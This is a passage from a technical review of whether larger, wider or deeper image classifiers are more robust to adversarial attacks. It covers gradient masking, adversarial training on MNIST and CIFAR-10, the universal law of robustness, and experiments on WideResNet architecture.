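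Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied width directly. They took a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, multiplied its number of filters by several factors, and trained each version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then measured the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after each attack, which is in effect the accuracy ratio. The ratio rose clearly with width under FGSM and PGD, but wider networks were more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

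Sun and colleagues also computed the gradient of the loss for the test images and found that its median size fell as the networks became wider, on all three datasets. FGSM and PGD rely on that gradient, while the Carlini-Wagner attack instead uses gradients computed from the scores. They concluded that extra capacity protects a network from attacks based on the loss without making it truly robust.

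That conclusion is slightly too strong. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small ℓ2 change but sets no limit on its size, and Sun and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded, not how much it had to change each image. A wide network could therefore be fooled more often even if fooling it required larger changes. Small gradients do not prove masking either. In another experiment in the same paper, enlarging the training set with generated images also shrank the gradients, but those networks eventually resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack too.

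### How the loss reaches zero

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, traced much of the apparent advantage to the gradient masking that very large scores cause. The problem starts with the margin m, the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the next highest. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is

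L = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = −∇ₓm / (1 + eᵐ)

The attacker needs the vector ∇ₓm, which shows how to change the pixels to shrink the margin m. The attacker gets it from the gradient of the loss, where it is multiplied by a factor that falls exponentially as m grows. This factor is about 0.0007 at a margin of 7.2 and about 0.000000007 at 18.7.

A small factor in the gradient would do no harm if the computer kept it exactly. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, and the ℓ2 version of PGD divides the gradient by its length, so the gradient's size does not affect either attack. But neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds 1 plus 0.000000007 to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the gradient is either zero or so distorted by rounding that its direction is of little use.

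Ordinary training produces such margins as a side effect. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, further training can lower the loss by enlarging the weights, which increases the margins. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits this growth, but many networks are trained without it.

Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a small CIFAR-10 network trained without a defence, using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The images on which the attack succeeded had an average margin of 7.2 and an average gradient length of 2.07. Where it failed, the average margin was 18.7 and the average gradient length was 0.03. The network's accuracy was 14.0% on FGSM images computed on the network itself and 13.2% on those computed on a second network, trained with weight decay. As with the adversarially trained Inception v3, the transferred attack was stronger, which is a sign of masked gradients.

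Their main correction is to replace the true label in the loss with the second most likely class and change the image to make that class more likely. The loss is large for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability, so its gradient is not rounded to zero. With PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, this reduced the network's accuracy from 3.82% to 0.03%. Dividing all the scores by a constant before computing the loss also helped, though less. The score-based loss in AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, serves the same purpose.

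This also explains the exception Sun and colleagues found. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack uses score differences, which have no exponential factor. Lee and Chandrakasan ran it on two of their CIFAR-10 networks, and it succeeded on every image. When they rewrote its objective in terms of cross-entropy, its success rate fell to 88.6% on the network trained without weight decay and 93.4% on the one trained with it. The images on which the attack failed had a loss of zero.

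### Width after the correction

Zero loss matters to a comparison of sizes because it affected wide networks more than narrow ones. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when Lee and Chandrakasan corrected the attack, for one CIFAR-10 design at width factors of 4 and 16.

| Attack | Width 4, with weight decay | Width 4, without | Width 16, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 4.48 | 8.71 | 19.48 |
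| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 4.51 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 0.57 | 2.84 | 15.29 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 2.14 | 3.79 | 19.62 |

The main width experiment used the same design with weight decay, with width factors from 1 to 16. The narrowest network had about 137,000 weights and the widest about 34.6 million, some 250 times as many. Under ordinary PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the widest network's robust accuracy was 10.14 points higher than the narrowest's. Under the corrected attack, the difference was 0.41 points. Lee and Chandrakasan gave both attacks the same number of random starts and gradient calculations, so the corrected attack's greater success did not come from extra computation.

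The corrected attack also addressed a smaller problem: a gradient computed at the clean image does not account for the abrupt switches that a perturbation causes in ReLU units and max pooling. In one network, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling outputs. The researchers replaced both components with smooth approximations when computing gradients. For PGD, this usually changed accuracy by about one point or less, so most of the correction came from fixing the zero-loss problem.

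The drop from 10.14 to 0.41 shows that the wider network's 10-point advantage under ordinary PGD came almost entirely from the attack's failures. It doesn't show that the two networks are equally robust. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is twice the customary one for CIFAR-10, and the corrected attack left the comparable network of width 4 with an accuracy of 0.03%. The narrowest and widest networks were probably both close to zero, where no large difference is possible. The wider network might still have needed a somewhat larger change to the image, which a measure of distortion could have detected.

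Lee and Chandrakasan also tested the effect of size by shrinking a large network after training. They repeatedly removed the smallest 25% of the remaining convolutional weights from a 28-layer WideResNet and retrained it briefly each time, until 7.5% of the weights were left. Without weight decay, accuracy fell by less than one point under the corrected attack but by more than 25 points under ordinary PGD, which would suggest that size protects a network. With weight decay, accuracy rose as the network shrank, by less than 0.4 points under the corrected attack and by 3.5 points under ordinary PGD. The repeated retraining had prolonged the weight decay, and networks with a lot of weight decay need more attack steps. One such network kept 7.11% accuracy after five steps of PGD and less than 0.1% after 100.

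Not every dataset followed this pattern. On SVHN, the measured gap between narrow and wide networks was only about 6 points, compared with about 25 on CIFAR-10. The larger SVHN networks were often less robust, and correcting the attack sometimes widened the gap. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, ordinary attacks overstated the advantage of wide VGG networks, but WideResNets of different widths hardly differed under either the ordinary or the corrected attack.

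Some evidence suggests that width itself benefits fully connected networks, which have no convolutional filters. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) measures class stability, a quantity based on how far inputs lie from the decision boundary, in networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer. Stability generally rose with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the eight-layer networks on MNIST, it fell at first as width increased, but these networks had trained for different lengths of time. When all of them trained for seven epochs, stability rose across the whole range of widths. Differences in training time can therefore distort a comparison of sizes even when the dataset and design stay the same.

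### ResNets for medical images

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, concluded instead that smaller networks are more robust, at least for medical images. They trained ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays (two classes), dermoscopy images of skin lesions (two classes) and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina (four classes). They trained each network from random weights ten times, on different splits of the data. They then made a second set of networks by continuing from these weights with adversarial training against PGD. The two sets have separate rows because their results differ. The figures are accuracies under PGD, with test budgets that appear to be on the scale of 0 to 255.

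| Images and test budget | Training | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1 | Undefended | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Dermoscopy, 0.1 | Undefended | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| OCT, 2 | Undefended | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |
| Chest X-ray, 10 | Adversarial | 82.1% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Dermoscopy, 1 | Adversarial | 82.4% | 74.5% | 80.0% | 74.9% |
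| OCT, 4 | Adversarial | 47.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 68.0% |

Among the undefended networks, ResNet-8 was the most robust on all three datasets, but the other three showed no steady trend with size. On dermoscopy images, ResNet-8 led ResNet-50 by 9.7 points, but the standard deviations were 10.6 and 14.9 points. Rodriguez and colleagues reported the undefended results in the table at whichever budget gave the largest gap between the most and least robust networks. Under FGSM, however, ResNet-50 was more robust than ResNet-8 on OCT scans, with 68.7% against 63.9%.

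The easiness of the tasks is a more plausible factor in these results than zero loss. All the networks had similar clean accuracy, around 95% to 97%, so the extra layers brought no gain on ordinary images. However, the ResNets' clean figures for OCT scans are identical to those for dermoscopy, which looks like a copying error. Zero loss is an unlikely explanation because Rodriguez and colleagues aimed their attacks at the least likely class, for which a confident network has a large loss. Even if gradients had been masked, this would have tended to make the larger networks look more robust.

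The most robust undefended network was a plain network with five convolutional layers rather than a ResNet. It kept 88.4%, 92.6% and 78.4% accuracy on the three datasets under the same PGD attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues call it the least complex of the five networks, but its wide layers and 7 by 7 pixel filters give it about 8.5 million weights. On each dataset its lead over ResNet-8 is larger than any difference among the ResNets, though only slightly on OCT scans (22.5 points against 20.7). Here too, design seems to matter more than size.

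After adversarial training, ResNet-8 was still the best on chest X-rays and dermoscopy images, while ResNet-50 was the best on OCT scans. The ranking on OCT scans also depends on the measure. ResNet-50 has the highest robust accuracy, but its ratio of robust to clean accuracy is 0.77, compared with 0.91 for ResNet-32. Their clean accuracies are 88.7% and 62.8%, respectively. The paper recommends that clinics unable to defend their models choose the smallest one that is accurate enough. That is reasonable for the undefended networks tested, but three datasets with such large variation are weak evidence for a general rule.

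### A trend across 36 models

The clearest trend in favour of size comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 ImageNet classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a change turned into errors. With N as the number of parameters, they fitted

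attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(N)

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters (a base-10 logarithm of 7.408), so the formula predicts a rate of 42.0%; the measured rate was close to 50%. DINOv2-G, a network that learned from unlabelled images, has 1.14 billion parameters, so the formula predicts 19.9%; the measured rate was 10.3%. The formula correctly predicts a lower rate for the larger network, but its prediction for DINOv2-G is almost ten percentage points too high, and it predicts a fall of only 13.4 points for a tenfold increase in size.

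Large models usually train on more images, so data rather than size could have been the cause. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula with both variables. In it, ten times the parameters lowers the rate by 12.5 points, and ten times the data lowers it by 0.5. The formula does not account for other differences among the 36 models. Most are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and only a few are convolutional. They also vary in training method and image size, as the models in the 2018 study did. The DINOv2 family gives a better controlled comparison because its four models, which range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters, were trained on the same 142 million images. The larger ones were also more robust.

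But these "attacks" are very different from PGD. They include random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, and patterns of circles or polygons laid over the picture. Others cut out the object and put it on a new background, add blur, noise or simulated weather, or replace the photograph with a painting or sketch. None uses the network's gradients or has a perturbation budget. People cope well with such changes. Six volunteers, choosing among ten classes, were right more than 93% of the time with one of the hardest polygon masks. Success rates for individual attacks also vary widely around the average. For one CLIP model, a network trained on images and their captions, the success rate was 2.3% for random saturation and 69.8% for the densest circle mask.

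The formula therefore describes how often a model fails when someone changes a picture without using that model. Gradient-based attacks, which compute the change from the model itself, can cause far more errors with far smaller changes, but Zimmerli and colleagues leave them to future work. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran such attacks on the smallest DINOv2 model, from the family that did best in the 2025 tests. With no defence, the model correctly classified 94.9% of clean images from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, but none after 50 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255.

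## Size when networks are trained against multi-step attacks

Undefended networks keep so little accuracy under a strong multi-step attack that it can hardly differ between sizes, but networks trained on PGD images keep enough to compare. Mądry and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each size separately on clean, FGSM and PGD images.

### Two widths on CIFAR-10

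The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a standard ResNet with one whose layers were ten times as wide, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The PGD column below shows results for a 20-step attack. The last column shows the average cross-entropy loss on the training images, which were attacked or clean depending on the type of training.

| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
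| Clean | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Clean | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Training on FGSM images left both the narrow and the wide network with 0% accuracy under PGD, so extra width did not make up for a weak training attack. Both networks also classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect called label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had seen on ImageNet.

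With PGD training, the wide network had higher accuracy than the ordinary ResNet on every measure, but its lead was 7.9 points in clean accuracy and only 2.1 points in robust accuracy. Its accuracy ratio was therefore lower, at 0.52 compared with 0.55, which makes it slightly less robust by the measure Kurakin and colleagues used. They had suspected that multi-step training failed on ImageNet because their networks were too small. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet was large enough for it to work.

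The training loss changed far more, from 1.11 for the standard network to 0.0218 for the wide one under PGD training. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 33% and 98% for the right class. The wide network had learned nearly all the attacked training images but misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. In this comparison, capacity was crucial for fitting the training set, but little of that benefit carried over to new images. Mądry and colleagues concluded more broadly that capacity is crucial for robustness.

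Their transfer attacks cast doubt on their further conclusion that capacity helps by itself, which they based on the wide undefended network doing better under FGSM than the standard one. When they computed the FGSM images on a separately trained copy of the same network, accuracy was 32.9% at the standard width and 21.3% at the larger one. For the wide network, the transferred attack was stronger than the white-box attack, which is a sign of masked gradients. Under the stronger of the two attacks on each network, accuracy was 21.3% for the wide network and 27.5% for the standard one. The PGD-trained networks show no such sign, since the white-box attack was stronger than the transferred one at both widths. The standard network's accuracy was 47.1% under seven steps of white-box PGD and 57.7% under PGD images from a copy.

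In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), Ye, Xu and colleagues trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 against PGD. They trained each at five widths, which show the shape of the curve better than two would. One design was LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers, and the other was ResNet-18, which has its normal size at width 16. The table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the accuracy ratio.

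| Width | LeNet: clean | Robust | Ratio | ResNet: clean | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 57.2% | 34.4% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 71.2% | 42.5% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 65.0% | 36.3% | 0.56 | 77.4% | 45.0% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 72.8% | 37.7% | 0.52 | 77.3% | 47.3% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 74.9% | 38.7% | 0.52 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 0.60 |

Robust accuracy rose with every doubling of width, which roughly quadrupled the number of weights. After the first few doublings, each gain was only one to two and a half percentage points. The ratio stayed near 0.60 in the ResNets and fell in the LeNets. The absolute figures are probably a little high, because Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose when in training to measure each network.

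The narrowest LeNet, in the first row, gives the same answer for every image. No attack can change its decisions, so its ratio is 1.00. The ratio therefore means little without the clean accuracy.

### The collapse of small networks

Mądry and colleagues had found the same collapse on MNIST. Their smallest network had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters, each followed by max pooling, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They doubled these numbers repeatedly, up to 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They published the results as curves, but Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same design and reported the numbers. Nearly all the weights are in the fully connected layers, so the table counts only those weights.

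| Width | Weights | Undefended, clean | PGD-trained, clean | PGD-trained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | 98.25% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | 51,000 | 98.72% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 4 | 203,000 | 99.07% | 98.15% | 91.38% |
| 8 | 808,000 | 99.20% | 98.85% | 93.51% |
| 16 | 3.2 million | 99.31% | 99.02% | 94.65% |

The undefended networks all had 0% accuracy under PGD. The two narrowest PGD-trained networks predicted "1" for every image, so they scored 11.35%, the share of 1s in the MNIST test set. Yet the same two designs classify more than 98% of clean digits correctly after ordinary training.

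Mądry and colleagues use a drawing to show why robustness may need a more complicated boundary. A straight line separates two groups of points, but it cuts through several of the squares around them, which represent the permitted images. Only a boundary that bends between the squares avoids them all. Such a boundary exists as long as squares from different classes do not overlap, which means that any two images from different classes must differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. At ε = 0.3 the difference has to exceed 0.6, and digits drawn in near-white on black will usually meet that condition. The drawing does not show how many parameters the bent boundary needs.

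On their account, a small network cannot represent this boundary, so training gives up accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. PGD training measures only the loss on attacked images, so until a network has learned to resist the attack, it gets a lower loss by ignoring the image. A network that gives all ten digits the same probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, on every image, and no attack can raise it. A network that classifies clean digits well but has no robustness is confidently wrong on attacked ones, where its loss can be much higher.

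Ye and colleagues obtained robust width-1 networks on MNIST by starting from larger networks and removing filters during adversarial training, so the collapse there is not mainly due to an inability to represent the boundary. Their method alternates between updating the weights on PGD images, with a penalty that pulls them towards a pruned copy of the network, and renewing that copy by keeping only the filters with the largest weights. A width-1 network pruned from width 4 had 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy. One pruned from width 8 reached 97.31% and 92.16%, which is more robust than the width-4 network trained directly. Masked gradients probably do not explain the result, because attacks transferred from larger networks were weaker than attacks on the pruned networks themselves.

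A network of about 13,000 weights can therefore be robust on MNIST, but ordinary adversarial training seldom finds the right weights. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with several optimizers and ten random seeds. Only two of the combinations ever avoided collapse, and their accuracy was still much lower than that of the pruned networks. Starting weights also matter at width 2, where training collapsed with weights inherited from networks of width 4 or 16 but reached 90.19% robust accuracy with weights from a width-8 network.

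Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, describe how training gets stuck. They prove that when the perturbation budget is large enough, a linear classifier has the lowest possible adversarial loss with all its weights set to zero. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but these usually start with small weights, and a large budget also makes the gradients small early in training, so the network stays near its starting point. Training can also get stuck when ReLU units die, meaning that they output zero for every image. Perturbations don't affect dead units, so adversarial training favours them. If every unit in a layer dies, no gradient reaches the earlier layers, and the later layers receive the same input for every image. In a narrow layer, fewer units have to die for this to happen, and Liu and colleagues found that smaller models are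 more likely to have dead layers.

One remedy is to start training with a perturbation budget of zero and raise it gradually. On MNIST with a final budget of 0.4, this reduced the error under Square Attack from 19.6% to 16.8%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) uses a similar remedy. Because training at a large budget fails from random weights, it starts from the weights of a network trained at a smaller budget.

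Mądry and colleagues found that their large robust network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single non-zero weight, which also suggests that MNIST needs little capacity. Each of these filters computes ReLU(αx − β) for one pixel value x, and its output is zero until x passes a threshold. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7, so a threshold between those values removes most of the attack. This defence does not work for colour photographs, so the collapse on MNIST is a poor guide to how large a robust network for photographs must be. Thresholds alone are not enough even on MNIST, because PGD fooled a network on every test image when the researchers built these features in by hand and left out adversarial training.

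### The universal law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a model with too few parameters cannot fit its training data smoothly, regardless of its architecture or how it was trained.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, with distances in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose that f should output +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that its sign is the decision. From an input where f is +1, an attacker has to move at least 1/L to bring the output down to zero. A small L therefore guarantees a certain robustness around every input that the model fits well.

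The theorem concerns n independent training examples, each with d input numbers and a label y between −1 and 1, and a family of models with p parameters. It rests on three assumptions.

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is astronomically large. Without such a condition, a single parameter with enough digits could encode every function one might need.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that a smooth function of the input is almost constant in high dimensions.
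- The labels contain noise. Even a predictor that knew the expected label for every input would have an average squared error of σ², which is greater than zero.

Isoperimetry has a precise form. For any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L and any t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 784, L = 1 and c = 1, the chance that f differs from its mean by 0.1 or more is at most 4%, and for 0.2 it is at most about 3 in 10 million. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere have this property if the inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1.

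Under these assumptions, the following holds with high probability for every model f in the family at once:

if (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ, then Lip(f) ≥ C · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here γ is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. A model can get below the noise level only by memorising some of the noise in its training labels. The bound is the minimum steepness that such a model must reach somewhere. In a convolutional network, a weight that the filter reuses across the image counts as one parameter. For a network with D layers, the general bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), but D almost disappears from the bound if the layers together do not stretch their inputs too much.

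The proof is simplest when the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the model has to fit them exactly. If a function f is chosen before anyone sees the data, isoperimetry implies that its outputs cluster around a single value, so they cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1. For at least one of the labels, the probability that f outputs it on a random input is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²). Each label occurs in a sizeable share of the n examples, so the probability that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

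Now take a family of N such functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large:

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² )

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters has infinitely many settings, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves a finite number and hardly changes the function. With 1,000 grid values per parameter, N is 1,000 to the power p, and log N is 6.9p. In general, log N grows in proportion to p, apart from logarithmic factors. Fitting the data therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², or equivalently L at least about √(nd/p).

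MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each. If the constants are set to 1, a model with one parameter per training image has a bound of √784 = 28. Lowering the bound to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 47 million. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as fitting it alone.

### The law against the MNIST experiment

MNIST images do not fill all 784 dimensions, because most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a digit. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replaced d with an effective dimension, the number of independent ways the images vary. Two published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allowed a range of 15 to 150, which puts nd between 900,000 and 9 million.

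Bubeck and Sellke compared this range with the curves of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million. The lower end of the predicted range is several times too high, but it is much closer than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, which gives tens of thousands. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. Their theorem concerns ℓ2 distances, training error and the steepest point of a function, while the experiment used an ℓ∞ attack and measured accuracy on test images. They also had to guess the noise level, and assumed it was the couple of percent of digits that a good ordinary model gets wrong.

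The shape of the curve does not fit the law well either. With d = 15 and the constants set to 1, √(nd/p) is 8.3 for the network of width 1 and halves with every doubling of width, to 4.2, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.5. This steady halving does not match the jump from 11% to 91% between widths 2 and 4. The difficulty of training small networks, which the law leaves out, explains the jump better.

The pruned networks of Ye and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the law. With about 13,000 weights, they have fewer parameters than there are training images, yet their robust accuracies are around 90%. Pruning does not avoid the theorem, because Bubeck and Sellke prove a version for models in which only s of the p parameters are non-zero, with s times a logarithmic factor replacing p. A more likely explanation is that the law does not apply to these networks. The best of them misclassifies 2.7% of clean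 test digits, so it may not fit the data below the assumed noise level. In that case it does not need to memorise noise, and the law sets no minimum size. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping, which ends training before a network starts to memorise noise, could avoid the law's conclusion in the same way.

Bubeck and Sellke also predicted how many parameters a robust ImageNet model would need. They multiplied n, which they took as 14 million, by an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 numbers in an image, and got 10 to 100 billion. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet then had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, so the lack of robust models might be due only to no one having trained a large enough network. But the prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. One estimate they cite for ImageNet is about 40,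 which gives 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. They have a reason to prefer a higher value, since images packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but they had not measured how many more.

### A test on 26 small networks

*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) checked the law on small datasets, using 26 networks with two convolutional layers each and between about 10,000 and 1 million parameters. The networks came from five families that differ in the number and size of filters and the number of fully connected units. Borji trained each network five times on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD. Larger networks scored higher on all three datasets, but the gains levelled off at some size, and some larger networks did worse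 than smaller ones.

Borji concluded that the results support the law, but this is hard to judge because the score is the average of clean and robust accuracy, so it can rise when robustness does not. If clean accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and robust accuracy stays at 5%, the score rises from 32.5% to 37.5%. When Borji divided the accuracies by clean accuracy, which removes this effect, the trend weakened but did not disappear. However, none of the networks were adversarially trained. Lee and Chandrakasan showed that ordinary PGD can fail more often on wide undefended networks than on narrow ones, and this alone could produce such a trend.

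Borji measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks after 10 or 15 passes through the training data, not the quantities in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem. A direct test of the theorem would take networks that fit their training data below the noise level, estimate their Lipschitz constants, and check whether these are at least of order √(nd/p). On MNIST, even the largest of the 26 networks is only at the lower end of the size that Bubeck and Sellke consider necessary for a smooth fit.

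*The Price of Robustness* adapts the law to classifiers. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes their Lipschitz constant ten times as large without changing any decision, so the paper instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In high dimensions, a classifier that fits its data below the noise level has a stability of at most order √(p/(nd)), so high stability again takes about nd parameters. The networks in the experiments had at least 99% accuracy on their training images, as the theory requires, and stability rose with width in both fully connected networks and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The paper estimates the distances by searching for a successful attack at increasing radii, so a search that fails more often on wide networks would exaggerate the trend.

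### Necessary, but not sufficient

Even where its assumptions hold, the law makes enough parameters necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. It sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a network with billions of parameters can be far steeper than that minimum. Size may do little by itself. Among the undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the ten-times-wider ResNet had a PGD accuracy of 3.5%, and 0.0% when the attack came from a copy. *The Price of Robustness* lists as an open question whether enough parameters and suitable training together would suffice. Earlier work that it cites proved that they do for one simplified model of neural networks and showed that they do not for another.

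A smooth fit to the training data is also not the same as robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit by constructing a function that stores the whole training set:

f(x) = Σ g(‖x − xᵢ‖) · yᵢ

The function g is a smooth bump that equals 1 at distance 0 and 0 at distance 1 or more. If the training inputs are at least 1 apart, f gives each one exactly its own label and changes slowly everywhere. But random points on a high-dimensional sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so nearly every new input is more than 1 away from every training input, and f returns 0. The model has enough parameters, is smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but it doesn't generalize to new data.

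Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error, smoothness and robust test error are related. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derive part of the answer. Let R be the average squared error on clean training data, and let the attacker move each input by up to ρ in the ℓ2 norm. A model with Lipschitz constant L then has a robust training error of at most (√R + Lρ)². Its robust error on new data is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise. The gap between the two is therefore at least

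σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ = 0.2, R = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. So a model that has smoothly memorised noisy labels can look robust on its training set and do much worse on new inputs. The wide PGD-trained ResNet has a large gap of this general kind, although its training labels contain little noise and its loss is not squared error.

The need for nd parameters also depends on isoperimetry, which no one has established for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. For arbitrary bounded distributions, a bound cited by More and colleagues requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). That is about 2.1 for 60,000 examples in 15 dimensions, and adding parameters cannot lower it because the bound does not depend on p.

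## Whether extra parameters help more as width or as depth

The universal law of robustness concerns the number of parameters in a network but not their placement. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of each part of a network on CIFAR-10 and found that removing parameters from certain parts can raise robust accuracy.

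### Shrinking the last stage

The experiments started from WideResNet-34-10, a standard network in robustness research. It has three stages of five blocks, and each block is a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them. The number of filters per layer doubles from one stage to the next (160, 320, 640), while the height and width of the image inside the network halve (32, 16, 8). A typical block in the last stage has 2 × 3 × 3 × 640 × 640 = 7.4 million weights, sixteen times as many as one in the first stage. The last stage therefore holds about three-quarters of the network's 46 million parameters, but it does only about a third of the computation because each filter is applied at fewer positions.

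In the depth experiment, each stage had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, which gives 125 combinations. In the width experiment, the researchers reduced the width factor of one stage at a time. They trained every network on PGD images with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD. The table shows some of the results, with the standard network in the first row of each group.

| Blocks per stage | Width factor per stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
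|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-10 | 46.2 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |
| 9-7-1 | 10-10-10 | 22.2 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 7-5-1 | 10-10-10 | 17.6 million | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-10 | 46.2 million | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-8 | 33.8 million | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-6 | 24.1 million | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 17.1 million | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-2 | 12.7 million | 86.79% | 53.95% |

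The standard network ranked 45th among the 125 depth settings. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. Robust accuracy varied by up to six points among networks with about 20 million parameters. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy.

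The two results for the standard network differ by 0.6 points, which roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. Picking the best of 125 networks also favours those that scored well by chance. The width results are more convincing because robust accuracy rises at each step as the last stage's width factor falls from 10 to 4. Clean accuracy barely changes, so better classification of clean images does not explain the narrower networks' gain in robustness.

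A network with fewer parameters does not always need less computation. Blocks in all three stages need about the same amount of computation, so the 9-7-1 network, with 17 blocks, needs slightly more than the standard one, with 15. The 10-10-4 network saves both parameters and computation.

The last stage can also be too small. Removing it lowered robust accuracy by about two points compared with the standard network. Cutting it to a single block with a width factor of 2 gave about 52% robust accuracy, no better than the standard network, though with 70% fewer parameters.

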